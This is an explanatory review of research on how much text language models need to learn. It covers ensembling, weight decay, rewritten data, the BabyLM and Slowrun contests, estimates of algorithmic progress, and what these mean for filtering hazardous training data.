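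The main problem turned out to be a setting called weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. Memorising individual passages tends to require large, specialised adjustments to the parameters, and weight decay makes these harder to keep. Developers usually set it to 0.1, a value inherited from GPT-3. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models did best at 3.2, about 30 times higher. With weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs all tuned, larger models kept getting better, following the formula

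loss = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02

where *N* is in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore have a loss of 3.43, and the formula puts a 1.4-billion-parameter model within 0.04 of that limit. To go lower, the researchers needed something other than size.

They turned to ensembling, an old technique in which several models make each prediction together. The models all train on the same text, but each starts from different random parameters and reads the text in a different order. One theory of why this helps is that a single model tends to rely on only some of the many useful patterns in text, and separate models miss different ones.

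Three models of 300 million parameters each did better together than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The predicted loss for an unlimited number of them was 3.34. Kim and colleagues then found that an ensemble does better when its members make more passes over the data and have less weight decay than would be best for a model working alone. Each member then overfits a little, which perhaps helps because the members learn more varied patterns. These settings lowered the predicted limit to 3.27, and letting the size of each model also go to infinity lowered it to 3.17.

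The researchers estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. This estimate relies on extrapolating twice to infinity. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

For 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla recipe recommends a model with only 10 million parameters. If each of the five models in the ensemble made 16 passes, as the researchers' rule for ensembles implies, the ensemble used about 10,000 times as much computation as training that small model once. A developer with a small, valuable collection of text might accept this, but nobody could afford it today for a corpus of ten trillion tokens.

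Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every prompt. Distillation avoids this by training one new model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had eight models with 300 million parameters each generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single 300-million-parameter student on the mixture. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57. The ensemble reached 3.32 and the student 3.36, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

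A single model can even teach another model of the same size. When the researchers did this with two 300-million-parameter models, the student reached a loss of about 3.43, the limit they had predicted for a single infinitely large model. The student may outperform its teacher because it starts from different random parameters, and so combines the patterns it would have learned by itself with those of its teacher, much like an ensemble of two models.

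Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, combined several of these ideas on Slowrun, an open competition to train models on 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate during each run and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, which avoided training every member of the ensemble from scratch. Each new copy learned partly from the text and partly from the previous copy's predictions. They then used some extra text to decide how much weight to give each copy. An ordinary ensemble of eight models trained for 256 epochs did as well as the competition's baseline recipe would with about 10 times as much text. With the same number of epochs, q0 raised that to 12 times, and training for 960 epochs raised it only to 12.9.

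### Mathematics in a trained model

These experiments all trained models from scratch. Kim and colleagues also tested marginal efficiency, by giving more mathematics to Llama 3.2 3B, a model Meta had already trained. The original recipe used 73 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Kim and colleagues used only 4 billion, but made several passes over them and combined eight models. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for the model trained on all 73 billion. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency.

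That is the largest factor in the paper, but part of it comes from reducing the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between adjustments to its parameters. A single model trained on the 4 billion tokens with the original settings scored 30.6%. A smaller batch size raised this to 34.5%, repeating the text raised it to 35.8%, and the ensemble added the rest. The model trained on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings, and better ones might have improved it too.

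This experiment is closer to the textbook argument than the others, but 4 billion tokens is the length of 20,000 textbooks. Llama could also already do some mathematics, scoring 24.3% without further training.

### How researchers calculate the saving

A data-efficiency factor converts an improvement in loss into an amount of text. Researchers train a baseline recipe on several amounts of text and fit a curve to its losses. They then read off how much text the baseline would need to match the better recipe. For the standard recipe with unlimited computation, Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

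loss = 1.89 + 1.30/*D*^0.23

where *D* is in billions of tokens. Setting the loss to 3.17 and solving for *D* gives 1.07 billion tokens. The better recipe used 0.2 billion, so the factor is 5.3, or 5.17 before the constants are rounded.

The factor is sensitive to small differences in loss. A change of 0.02 in the limit of 3.17 would move it by about 7%, and the researchers' limits for single models varied by up to 0.02 when they repeated the training with different random numbers.

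The factor also depends on the scaling law used for the baseline. Xu and colleagues calculated the benefit of one technique at 200 million tokens with four such laws and got factors from 1.06 to 1.47. Chai and Xiong avoid fitted laws for this reason and read the value of repeated text directly from the losses of models they trained on new text. They found that repeated text keeps more of its value when a model has more training tokens per parameter. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, had concluded the opposite from a fitted law.

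A weak baseline can make a new method look much better than it is. Diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens, had seemed to learn more from repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay. The diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, lower than the 3.88 of an ordinary model of the same size. With much stronger weight decay, the ordinary model did slightly better, with a loss of 3.42 compared with 3.48. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from the ordinary model overfitting.

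### Rewriting the text

Another way to get more out of a text is to have a language model rewrite it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again started with 200 million tokens of web text, about 164,000 documents. They tried three methods, with up to 32 generated passages for each document:

- **Rephrasing.** Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, rewrote each document as an encyclopedia article, 32 times over. A new model trained on a mixture of the originals and the rewritten versions. This was worth 1.48 times as much original text, and the gain had almost levelled off by the 32nd version.
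- **Stitching.** The researchers joined all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end. This raised the factor to 1.64 without requiring any more generated text.
- **Latent thoughts.** Llama explained how each part of a document leads to the next, and the researchers inserted the explanations into the document. This was worth 1.80 times as much text.

The researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, which makes the results more surprising, since the new models spent most of their training on text in a different style. They think megadocs help partly because a model can train on them for longer before it overfits. With the settings best for simple rephrasing, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of versions.

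The main objection to counting these gains as data efficiency is that Llama had trained on trillions of tokens. The new model learned from 200 million tokens of web text plus whatever Llama added from its training. This objection applies especially to latent thoughts, because the prompt instructed Llama to include "any missing background knowledge".

Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give reasons to think that the gains don't come only from Llama's knowledge. If they did, a more capable student model should benefit less, but models with 1.5 billion parameters gained more than models with 300 million. Earlier studies also found that making the rewriting model larger stops helping beyond some point. And when two of the same researchers previously studied learning from a small set of articles, Llama improved by training on its own rewritten versions of them.

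These are good reasons to think that rewriting does more than copy a teacher, but they don't show that a model could do this after reading only 200 million tokens. The Llama that improved itself had already read trillions, and a smaller version with a billion parameters was too weak to produce useful rewrites. A comparison between a model's reading and a person's should therefore include what the rewriting model read. That earlier reading matters little to a developer who has scarce text and a capable model to rewrite it.

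### Hiding part of the text

Masked-input regularisation, the technique that Xu and colleagues tested with four scaling laws, needs no outside model. During training, the model processes each passage twice, once intact and once with up to half of the tokens hidden, predicting the next token both times. Because the hidden tokens may include the few telltale words that would let the model recall a memorised passage, it has to learn patterns that also work in other texts.

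The technique lowered the loss at all five model sizes, even with strong weight decay. By the SoftQ law, it had the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much text at 200 to 400 million tokens, but only 1.06 times as much at 100 million. Tests of ability provide weaker evidence. The most impressive gain was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would give 50%.

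### How far the savings add up

The factors below have different baselines, so they can't all be multiplied together.

| Method | Unique text | Compared with | Times less text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely large model, by the Chinchilla law | any amount | best division of a computing budget | 7.1–8.5 |
| About five passes through the text | 500 million tokens | one pass through new text | about 3 |
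| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 200 million tokens | standard recipe, with repetition | 2.29 |
| The same with an infinite ensemble | 200 million tokens | standard recipe, with repetition | 5.17 |
| q0 | 100 million tokens | the Slowrun baseline | 12.9 |
| Rewritten text | 200 million tokens | strong weight decay | 1.48–1.80 |
| Masked-input regularisation | 200–400 million tokens | strong weight decay | about 1.3 |
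| Attention Latent Feedback | new text throughout | ordinary model of the same size | 1.38 |
| Ensemble on mathematical text | 4 billion tokens | original settings, 73 billion tokens | 17.5 |

The savings from an infinitely large model (a limit of 7.1 to 8.5) overlap with those from infinite ensembles (5.17), because those ensembles already consist of infinitely large models. The savings from self-distillation also overlap with those from ensembling. In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues predicted a loss of 3.32 for an ensemble of unlimited self-distilled models and 3.31 for one of unlimited ordinary models.

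The gains from rewriting text and from ensembling combine. All three rewriting methods lowered the limit for ensembles by at least 0.12. On the researchers' curve, that is equivalent to using about 1.5 times as much text, roughly the gain that rephrasing gives a single model. Masked-input regularisation combines with strong weight decay, but nobody has tested it together with large ensembles and rewritten text.

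Even under generous assumptions, most of the gap between models and people would remain. If repetition, infinite ensembles, latent thoughts, masking and the new architecture combined perfectly, they would cut the text a model needs by a factor of about 54. By Patel's figures, a model trains on 50,000 to 500,000 times as much text as a person encounters, so this would still leave a gap of roughly 900 to 9,000 times. With the 5.17-fold saving alone, a developer who now uses 10 trillion tokens would still need 1.9 trillion, almost 10,000 times what a person encounters.

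This is only a rough guide, because the factors compare training recipes at the same loss, while the ratio between models and people compares total amounts of text. The experiments are also tiny. Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on at most 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times less than a current corpus. Their fitted curves, which they describe as noisy, suggest that the saving would stay the same with more text. Qin and colleagues found that using more computation in place of data, by repeating or paraphrasing text, works less well as models and corpora grow.

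Patel concludes from the limits of increasing model size that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether". In a scaling law, a training recipe can save a fixed proportion of the text at every scale, or it can have a higher exponent, so that each further improvement takes less additional text. The three recipes of Kim and colleagues appear to save only a fixed proportion, since their exponents were all 0.23 or 0.24. At 0.23, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about 20 times as much text. Doubling the exponent would reduce that to about 4.5 times, and the saving would grow with every further improvement. None of the experiments here has produced such a change, although fits to so few points might not reveal one.

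A fivefold saving would matter for data filtering, even though models would still need far more text than people do. If the saving carried over to a hazardous field, a model could learn as much from a fifth of the hazardous text that the filter misses. A developer could compensate by making the filter miss a fifth as much, for example by raising its recall from 98% to about 99.6%.

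## Competitions to train models on small corpora

In two public contests, researchers train the best model they can on no more language than a child might hear. BabyLM, which academic and industry researchers have run since 2023, tests what models know about language after training on at most 100 million words. NanoGPT Slowrun, which the AI research lab Q Labs started in February 2026, ranks models by their loss after training on 100 million tokens. The best BabyLM models are about as good at grammar as a model with 70 billion parameters, and the Slowrun record matches a standard model trained on about 13 times as much text. But neither contest measures how much text a model needs to learn a specialised field.

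### BabyLM's rules and tests

BabyLM has two main tracks, Strict and Strict-Small, which limit the corpus to 100 million and 10 million words respectively. Entrants can collect their own text or use the organisers' corpus, which Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. About 29 million of its words come from speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. The rest is conversation and the simplified English edition of Wikipedia.

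At first, entrants could train on their corpus as many times as they liked. In 2024, models trained for more passes did better, which favoured teams with more computing power. The organisers also thought it implausible that a child hears every sentence hundreds of times. Since 2025, entrants can train a model on at most a billion words in total, counting repeats, or 100 million in the smaller track. For most entrants, that allows ten passes.

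The contest's website, BabyLM (2026), gives two scientific reasons for keeping the corpora so small. Researchers can use small corpora to cheaply test methods that might later help larger models, and a model that learns from as much language as a child does could help explain how children learn language.

The 2025 tests fall into two groups. One measures ability:

- Grammar. The model reads pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and should give the grammatical one a higher probability. The test is called BLiMP.
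- Understanding. After some fine-tuning, the model answers questions about a passage or decides whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks come from two older collections, GLUE and SuperGLUE.
- Knowledge of words and the world. One test, EWoK, covers common sense and everyday knowledge. Another checks whether the model can work out that an invented kind of thing shares the properties of the larger category it belongs to.
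- Keeping track. The model reads about objects going in and out of numbered boxes, then picks the correct contents of a box from five options.

The other group of tests measures how closely a model resembles people. One test compares the model's loss on each word with the time people took to read it. People slow down at unexpected words, so a model that predicts words as people do should have a higher loss where people read more slowly. Other tests compare the past tenses that models and people choose for invented verbs such as "veed", and the order in which models and children learn words.

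### The winners since 2023

The winners of the first round used a design called LTG-BERT. Like other BERT models, it learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, rather than by predicting the next token. Warstadt and colleagues reported that the LTG-BERT entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The comparison used tests of grammar and language understanding, so it doesn't mean that the winners knew as much about the world as the larger models did.

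GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, kept most of this design but trained one model both to fill in hidden tokens and to predict the next token. The model predicts each hidden token at the position just before it, where an ordinary model predicts the next token, so the two tasks can share the same output.

In 2025 the organisers retrained GPT-BERT within the new limit on passes, as a baseline. They also trained a plain GPT-2 and added a track in which a model could learn from a larger one. For each track, the table shows the scores of the winning entry and the best baseline on each group of tests. Higher scores are better.

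| Track | Tests | Winner | Score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | Ability | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 100 million words | Human-likeness | CLASS-IT | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| 10 million words | Ability | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| 10 million words | Human-likeness | MoEP | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Learning from a larger model | Ability | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Learning from a larger model | Human-likeness | BLM | 20.8 | 20.4 |

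No entry beat GPT-BERT in the 100-million-word track. Charpentier and colleagues say in the abstract of the published proceedings that some entries in this track outperformed earlier methods, but the scores don't support this. The most popular approach was curriculum learning, or choosing the order in which the model reads its text, such as from easy to hard. The best results again came from changing what the model learns to predict or how it works internally. AMLM, for example, hides the tokens that the model currently predicts least accurately.

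AMLM's better method also let it match the plain GPT-2 on the ability tests with less than a tenth as much text. It scored 58.3 after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 55.4 after training on 100 million. The organisers did little to tune GPT-2, though, and GPT-BERT came within a point of AMLM in the smaller track.

Some entries did about as well on grammar as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but all of them did worse than both Llama and people on the understanding tasks. Another paper at the 2025 workshop tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as staying relevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

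The contest also provides some evidence on two explanations for why children need so little language: adults teach them, and they can see what people are talking about. BLM, the winner among models that learned from a larger one, wrote endings for stories and learned from a Llama model's scores for their coherence, readability and creativity. It barely beat the baseline in its own track and did much worse than GPT-BERT, which had no teacher. No model trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and the only such entry in 2025 didn't either. This is weak evidence against the two explanations, because a score out of ten is a poor substitute for a parent's reply, and the way the organisers supplied the pictures may have held entrants back.

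In 2026 the organisers merged both of these tracks into the main ones, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, so any entrant can now use pictures or a teacher. Everything the teacher writes for the model counts towards the word limit, but the text the teacher trained on doesn't, unless the model copies the teacher's full list of probabilities. The teacher can therefore pass on some of what it learned from trillions of tokens, as Llama could when it rewrote documents for Kim and colleagues.

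The 2026 round also has a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a combined 100 million words. The organisers cleaned their corpus after researchers found racist and sexualised text in it. GPT-BERT is still the baseline. The organisers scheduled the workshop for 28 October 2026 in Budapest, at the language-processing conference EMNLP, according to ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop* (2026).

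### NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is the code repository for a contest that gives entrants 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text, and ranks them by their models' loss on unseen text. Entrants can train on the text as many times as they like. The name plays on "speedruns", contests to train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible. Slowrun's organisers argue that ranking by speed excludes slow methods that might learn more from the same text. The unlimited track has a practical cap of 64 high-end chips for a week, about 100,000 times the computation needed to train a small standard model on the text once. Other tracks allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight chips.

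Q Labs built the first baseline in three steps:

1. It compared several optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. One called Muon did best.
2. It made the model larger. This stopped helping, and a model with 2.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 1.4 billion.
3. It added very strong weight decay, as Kim and colleagues had done, and the larger model became the better one. Dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the model's internal signals at each step of training, helped a little more.

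The result was a loss of 3.402 after 47 minutes of training, at a cost of about $12.

At launch, Q Labs gave this baseline a data-efficiency factor of 2.4. The comparison was with modded-nanogpt, a program that speedrun contestants had tuned for fast training. Q Labs later switched to nanochat, another program for training small models. Mandal and colleagues list the losses that nanochat models reach with between 100 million and 2 billion tokens, so the factors for all the records can be worked out on the same scale:

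| Date (2026) | Main change | Loss | Factor against nanochat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with strong weight decay | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Ensemble of eight models | 3.264 | 5.2 |
| 4 March | Changes to the model's internal design | 3.185 | 6.4 |
| 5 March | Each model trains 1.5 times as long | 3.166 | 6.9 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0 |
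| 18 March | Repeated layers, 12 models | 3.081 | 9.1 |
| 19 March | More repetition of layers, larger models | 3.045 | 10.1 |
| 31 March | 20 models, averaged differently | 3.024 | 11.0 |
| 23 April | Models also predict tokens further ahead | 3.001 | 12.1 |
| June | q0 | 2.987 | 12.9 |

On this scale the launch baseline had a factor of 3.9, so the improvement since launch is 3.3-fold. The rise from 2.4 to 12.9 is about fivefold, but a little over a third of that comes from the change of reference model.

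Ensembling produced the largest early gain. The next big one came from training each new model partly on the predictions of the one before. In mid-March entrants began repeating layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Q Labs found that it could run layers 15 to 24 several times before running the last five. This gives the model more computation for each token without adding parameters it could use to memorise the text. With these methods, an ensemble of ten 1.8-billion-parameter models matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. This is the tenfold figure Q Labs announced on 19 March.

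The June record came from q0, the method that saves many copies of a model during a few long training runs. Having each copy learn from the previous one still helps. When Mandal and colleagues left this out of their main 256-epoch version, its loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028 and the factor fell from 12.0 to 10.8.

Each improvement now needs much more computation. The April record took 68 hours on 32 chips, which would cost about $4,000 at the price Q Labs gives for its baseline. Three days later, a single model in the one-hour track reached a loss of 3.195. Its factor is 6.1, about half that of the 68-hour run, and training it would cost roughly $15.

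### How the reference model affects the factor

Part of the factor comes from ordinary training rather than from ensembles or other new methods. Q Labs describes its nanochat baseline as making one pass through the text, while entrants can make hundreds. The losses Mandal and colleagues report for ordinary training of a single model give a factor of 2.3 after one pass and 4.0 after four. A developer would get the larger factor just by repeating the text a few times. Kim and colleagues' baseline already included repetition, so their factor of 5.17 isn't directly comparable with Slowrun's 12.9.

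The factor also becomes more sensitive to small improvements in loss as it rises, because each extra token lowers the nanochat models' loss by less. Going from 200 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.52, but going from 1 billion to 1.4 billion lowers it by only 0.08. An improvement of 0.02 in loss would hardly have changed the factor at launch, but now adds about one to it.

Mandal and colleagues also calculated a factor of 16 from accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. That number is less certain, because a change of one percentage point in average accuracy would move it to about 13 or 19.

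### Learning facts from a small corpus

A small corpus is enough to learn grammar because almost every sentence contains examples of it. A particular fact may appear once or not at all, and if it is missing and can't be inferred from other text, no training method will teach it to the model. The BabyLM results fit this pattern. The best models in the 100-million-word track scored around 80% on grammar, but every model scored below 60% on EWoK, the test of everyday knowledge, where guessing would score 50%.

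The organisers also left out any new test that a model couldn't reasonably pass after training on their corpus. This is fair to the entrants, but the contest therefore can't measure how much a model would learn about a subject that its corpus barely covers. A good score by a BabyLM model is little evidence of whether a filtered model could learn virology from the text left after filtering.

Slowrun provides better evidence on facts, because more intensive training on the same amount of text helped models answer science questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%, the nanochat model trained on 100 million tokens scored 30%. The largest version of q0 scored 49%, about what a nanochat model reaches with 1.3 billion tokens. The text presumably contained the facts needed for some of those extra answers, but the standard model had not learned them. This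 supports the textbook argument's premise that better methods let a model learn more from limited text, though school science is much more common on the web than the subjects developers filter out.

The BabyLM organisers looked into replacing the fine-tuned tests with prompts that state the task without giving examples, but concluded that models trained on so little text don't develop reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanisms for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. If so, a model that learned language as efficiently as a child might still be unable to use a textbook in its prompt.

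### From millions of tokens to trillions

Q Labs chose 100 million tokens because that is small enough to make unusual methods practical. It says in its repository that whether the winning methods will work at larger scales is an open question.

In November 2026 the lab published a scaling law that addresses this question. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, start from the three terms of the Chinchilla law, count every pass through the text as new data, and add a penalty for overfitting. They then subtract the gain from ensembling:

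gain = *F*/(*N*^ν × *U*^ε × *R*^ρ) × (1 − 1/*M*)^μ

Here *N* is the size of each model, *U* the number of unique tokens, *R* the number of passes and *M* the number of models in the ensemble. The other letters are constants fitted to the training runs. The second factor is zero for a single model and approaches one as the ensemble grows, so each additional model helps less. Because *U* is in the denominator of the first factor, the law predicts that ensembling will lower the loss by less when there is more text, provided the exponent of *U* is positive.

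The researchers extrapolate the law to 5 trillion tokens. They calculate that the best use of 10^29 operations would be an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters as the 250 billion given by the Chinchilla recipe. Training the Chinchilla-sized model would take about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, so the ensemble would need about 13,000 times as much computation. They checked their rules for choosing weight decay and other settings at up to 16 times the computation of the runs they had fitted, but nobody has tested the calculation for 5 trillion tokens.

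Experiments on other kinds of data suggest which methods are more likely to scale. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied a recipe similar to q0 to chemical structures, DNA and crystals. Models trained this way matched standard models trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals, so the methods are not just tuned to web text. In tests on molecules that removed one part of the recipe at a time, repeating layers mattered more as the dataset grew, while learning from the previous copy helped most when data was scarcest. If language models behave the same way, a developer with trillions of tokens would benefit from only some of the techniques behind the Slowrun record.

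### Counting repeated passes

The largest version of q0 made a total of 960 passes through its 100 million tokens across five training runs, processing 96 billion tokens. A BabyLM entrant may process at most a billion words, or about 1.3 billion tokens. The Slowrun record therefore used more than 70 times as many tokens as BabyLM would permit, even though both contests allow about the same amount of distinct text.

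BabyLM's limit is better for comparing models with children, since no child hears a story 960 times. Slowrun's is more useful for questions about data filtering, because a filter limits how much distinct text about a subject reaches the model but not how many times the model can train on it.

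## How fast the gap is closing and what forecasters expect

Measured by total training text, the gap between models and people has been widening. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion in 2025, while children hear about as much language as they ever did. But models also became much more capable in those years, so the totals don't show whether a model now needs less text to reach a given level. Published rates of "algorithmic progress", which range from about threefold to tenfold a year, measure savings in computation rather than text. The limited evidence on text suggests much slower progress, and people who expect a learner as efficient as a human are mostly counting on a breakthrough.

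### Savings in computation and savings in text

The best-known rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how quickly the computation needed to reach a given loss had fallen. It halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold saving each year. Later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of 38 different tests on a single scale and arrived at about sixfold a year. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, gave a best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

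All of these figures describe compute efficiency. Because training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, a developer can save computation by reducing either the parameters (*N*) or the tokens (*D*). A threefold saving could mean training on a third of the text, or training a model with a third of the parameters on the same amount of text.

Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^22 operations. A design called mixture-of-experts sends each token through only some of a model's parameters. If such a model reached the same loss with 5 billion parameters active for each token, training would take half as many operations, 3 × 10^22, but would still use a trillion tokens of text. These numbers are invented, but the technique is common, and Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, credits it with reducing computation by a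 factor of two or perhaps three.

Some advances save computation by using more text. Under the Chinchilla recipe, developers use a given amount of computation to train a smaller model on a larger corpus than they had been using. Ho and Besiroglu's team calculated that this cut the computation needed at the scale of the largest models by a factor of two to four. Ensembles save text but require far more computation, so they would appear as a step backwards on a chart of compute efficiency, where the Chinchilla recipe would appear as progress.

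### Where the savings came from

The eight-month halving time implies a 22,000-fold saving in computation from 2014 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. Their experiments on the main ones accounted for less than a tenfold saving in small models, and their survey of other research added a further factor of less than ten. That leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained at small scale.

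They traced most of the rest to inventions that help more as models grow. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the basis of today's language models. According to Epoch AI's account of these experiments, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, but that is far beyond the scale of anything the researchers trained.

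If this is right, much of the measured progress came from making models with an old design larger. Byrnes imagines developers adopting the Transformer in 2018 and then only making it bigger. The usual method would show progress every year, even though the algorithm had stayed the same. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to train a model on as little text as a child hears, because such a model would normally be small, and Gundlach and colleagues found the least progress in small models.

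Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, leaving aside the Transformer itself, have saved about tenfold, or 30% a year. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to engineering that makes better use of particular chips. As a check, he considers the cost of matching GPT-2, which took about $43,000 to train in 2019. A recent model trained with nanochat does as well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this split:

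- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 times from engineering for particular hardware
- 8 times from better data

The factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses he chose to show that his account could fit the total. He says he has no experience training language models.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, tested this more directly. It combined training recipes and public text collections from successive years between 2019 and 2025, used each combination to train small models, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the GPT-2 recipe to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

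The second figure, a 3.7-fold saving in computation, allows a rough estimate of the saving in text. When a developer divides a computing budget in the best way, the number of tokens grows roughly with the square root of the budget. The 3.7-fold saving then corresponds to about 1.9 times less text over six years, or just over 11% a year. The researchers did not measure this saving in text, and the recipes it describes were mostly designed to save computation.

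The experiment was also very small, with the largest runs using 10^19 operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of what Chinchilla needed. The researchers point out that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think many new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs.

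Better data and better learning affect filtering differently. A developer who selects more instructive text can reach a given score with fewer tokens, but the model is no better at learning from a particular page. This selection does not make the residue more instructive, because nobody chooses the residue for quality.

### Whether models learn more from each page

Patel doubts that they do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he writes that it is unclear whether training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and he attributes most of the improvement in models to more and better data. He includes reinforcement learning in this, since he sees it as a way of turning computation into new training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker identifies the successful attempts, and the model learns to produce more like them.

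Patel's main evidence is how quickly competitors catch up. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but can't copy its design or training settings that way. He argues that catching up would be harder if those secrets were driving progress. This is stronger evidence against the idea that a few companies have a large lead in secret methods than against the idea that methods have improved for everyone, because the lag would be just as short if all developers knew the better techniques.

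Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, supports Patel's view. He expects that Llama 2, from 2023, would easily beat the much newer Qwen 3 at knowing about obscure forum posts from 2008 or recognising spam from different periods. Qwen 3 is better at nearly everything people care about because its developers chose text that teaches those things. On this view, part of the apparent increase in learning speed comes from training models on a narrower range of material.

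No published series appears to track how much text each year's best recipe needs to reach a fixed loss. Ho and colleagues come closest, because the formula in their 2024 paper has separate terms for how efficiently models use parameters and data. They compared a 2012 model with GPT-3 and attributed 81% of the improvement to larger models and corpora, 16.8% to more efficient use of data, and 2.1% to more efficient use of parameters.

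Taken at face value, that comparison shows that nearly all the algorithmic progress saved data. But the researchers warn that their method can't distinguish better text from better use of the same text, which is what Patel and his critics disagree about. Models and corpora also grew together over the period, which makes it hard to separate their effects. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that new algorithms for image recognition had saved a lot of computation but had no discernible effect on how many images a model needed.

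Data efficiency has risen quickly in at least one area. Dorner (2021), whose results Ho and Besiroglu's team summarise, found that the practice AI systems needed to learn Atari games and simulated physical control tasks halved every 5 to 18 months, a 1.6-fold to 5.3-fold improvement each year. Researchers in that area were trying to reduce the practice needed, whereas few developers of large language models have tried to reduce the data their models need. The Slowrun record also rose quickly, but mostly through methods that take far more computation, so that pace could not continue for long.

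### Automated researchers

The most detailed argument that the gap will close is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It concedes that today's methods need far too much data to automate the whole economy, and argues that developers won't have to rely on them:

1. Using today's methods, developers build AI systems that are as good as human researchers at improving AI.
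2. Those systems speed up research inside a data centre, and the better systems that result speed it up further. This is the "intelligence explosion" of the title.
3. They find a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does, or less.
4. The algorithm also works on tasks outside the data centre, which AI can then learn from a modest number of examples.

For step 3, Forethought's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. It sees four ways to develop one: better training from scratch, better in-context learning, training data that models generate for themselves, and an entirely new approach to AI. It is most doubtful about the first, partly because it is unclear how much training from scratch has improved so far. The route matters for data filtering because a model with excellent in-context learning could make good use of a textbook in its prompt and still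 learn little from fragments in its training data.

Step 4 depends on the distinction between a trained model and a learning algorithm. A model trained to play chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. If the new algorithm is similarly general, it could learn biology quickly even if it was developed on other subjects.

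Forethought also identifies a problem with step 2. Today's models understand the Transformer because they trained on millions of explanations, discussions and programs that people wrote about it. There would be no such material about a technique that AI had just invented, and a model that learns slowly from small amounts of data would struggle to master it. The automated researchers would therefore be held back by the weakness they were trying to fix. Forethought expects this and similar problems to slow the process, but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes.

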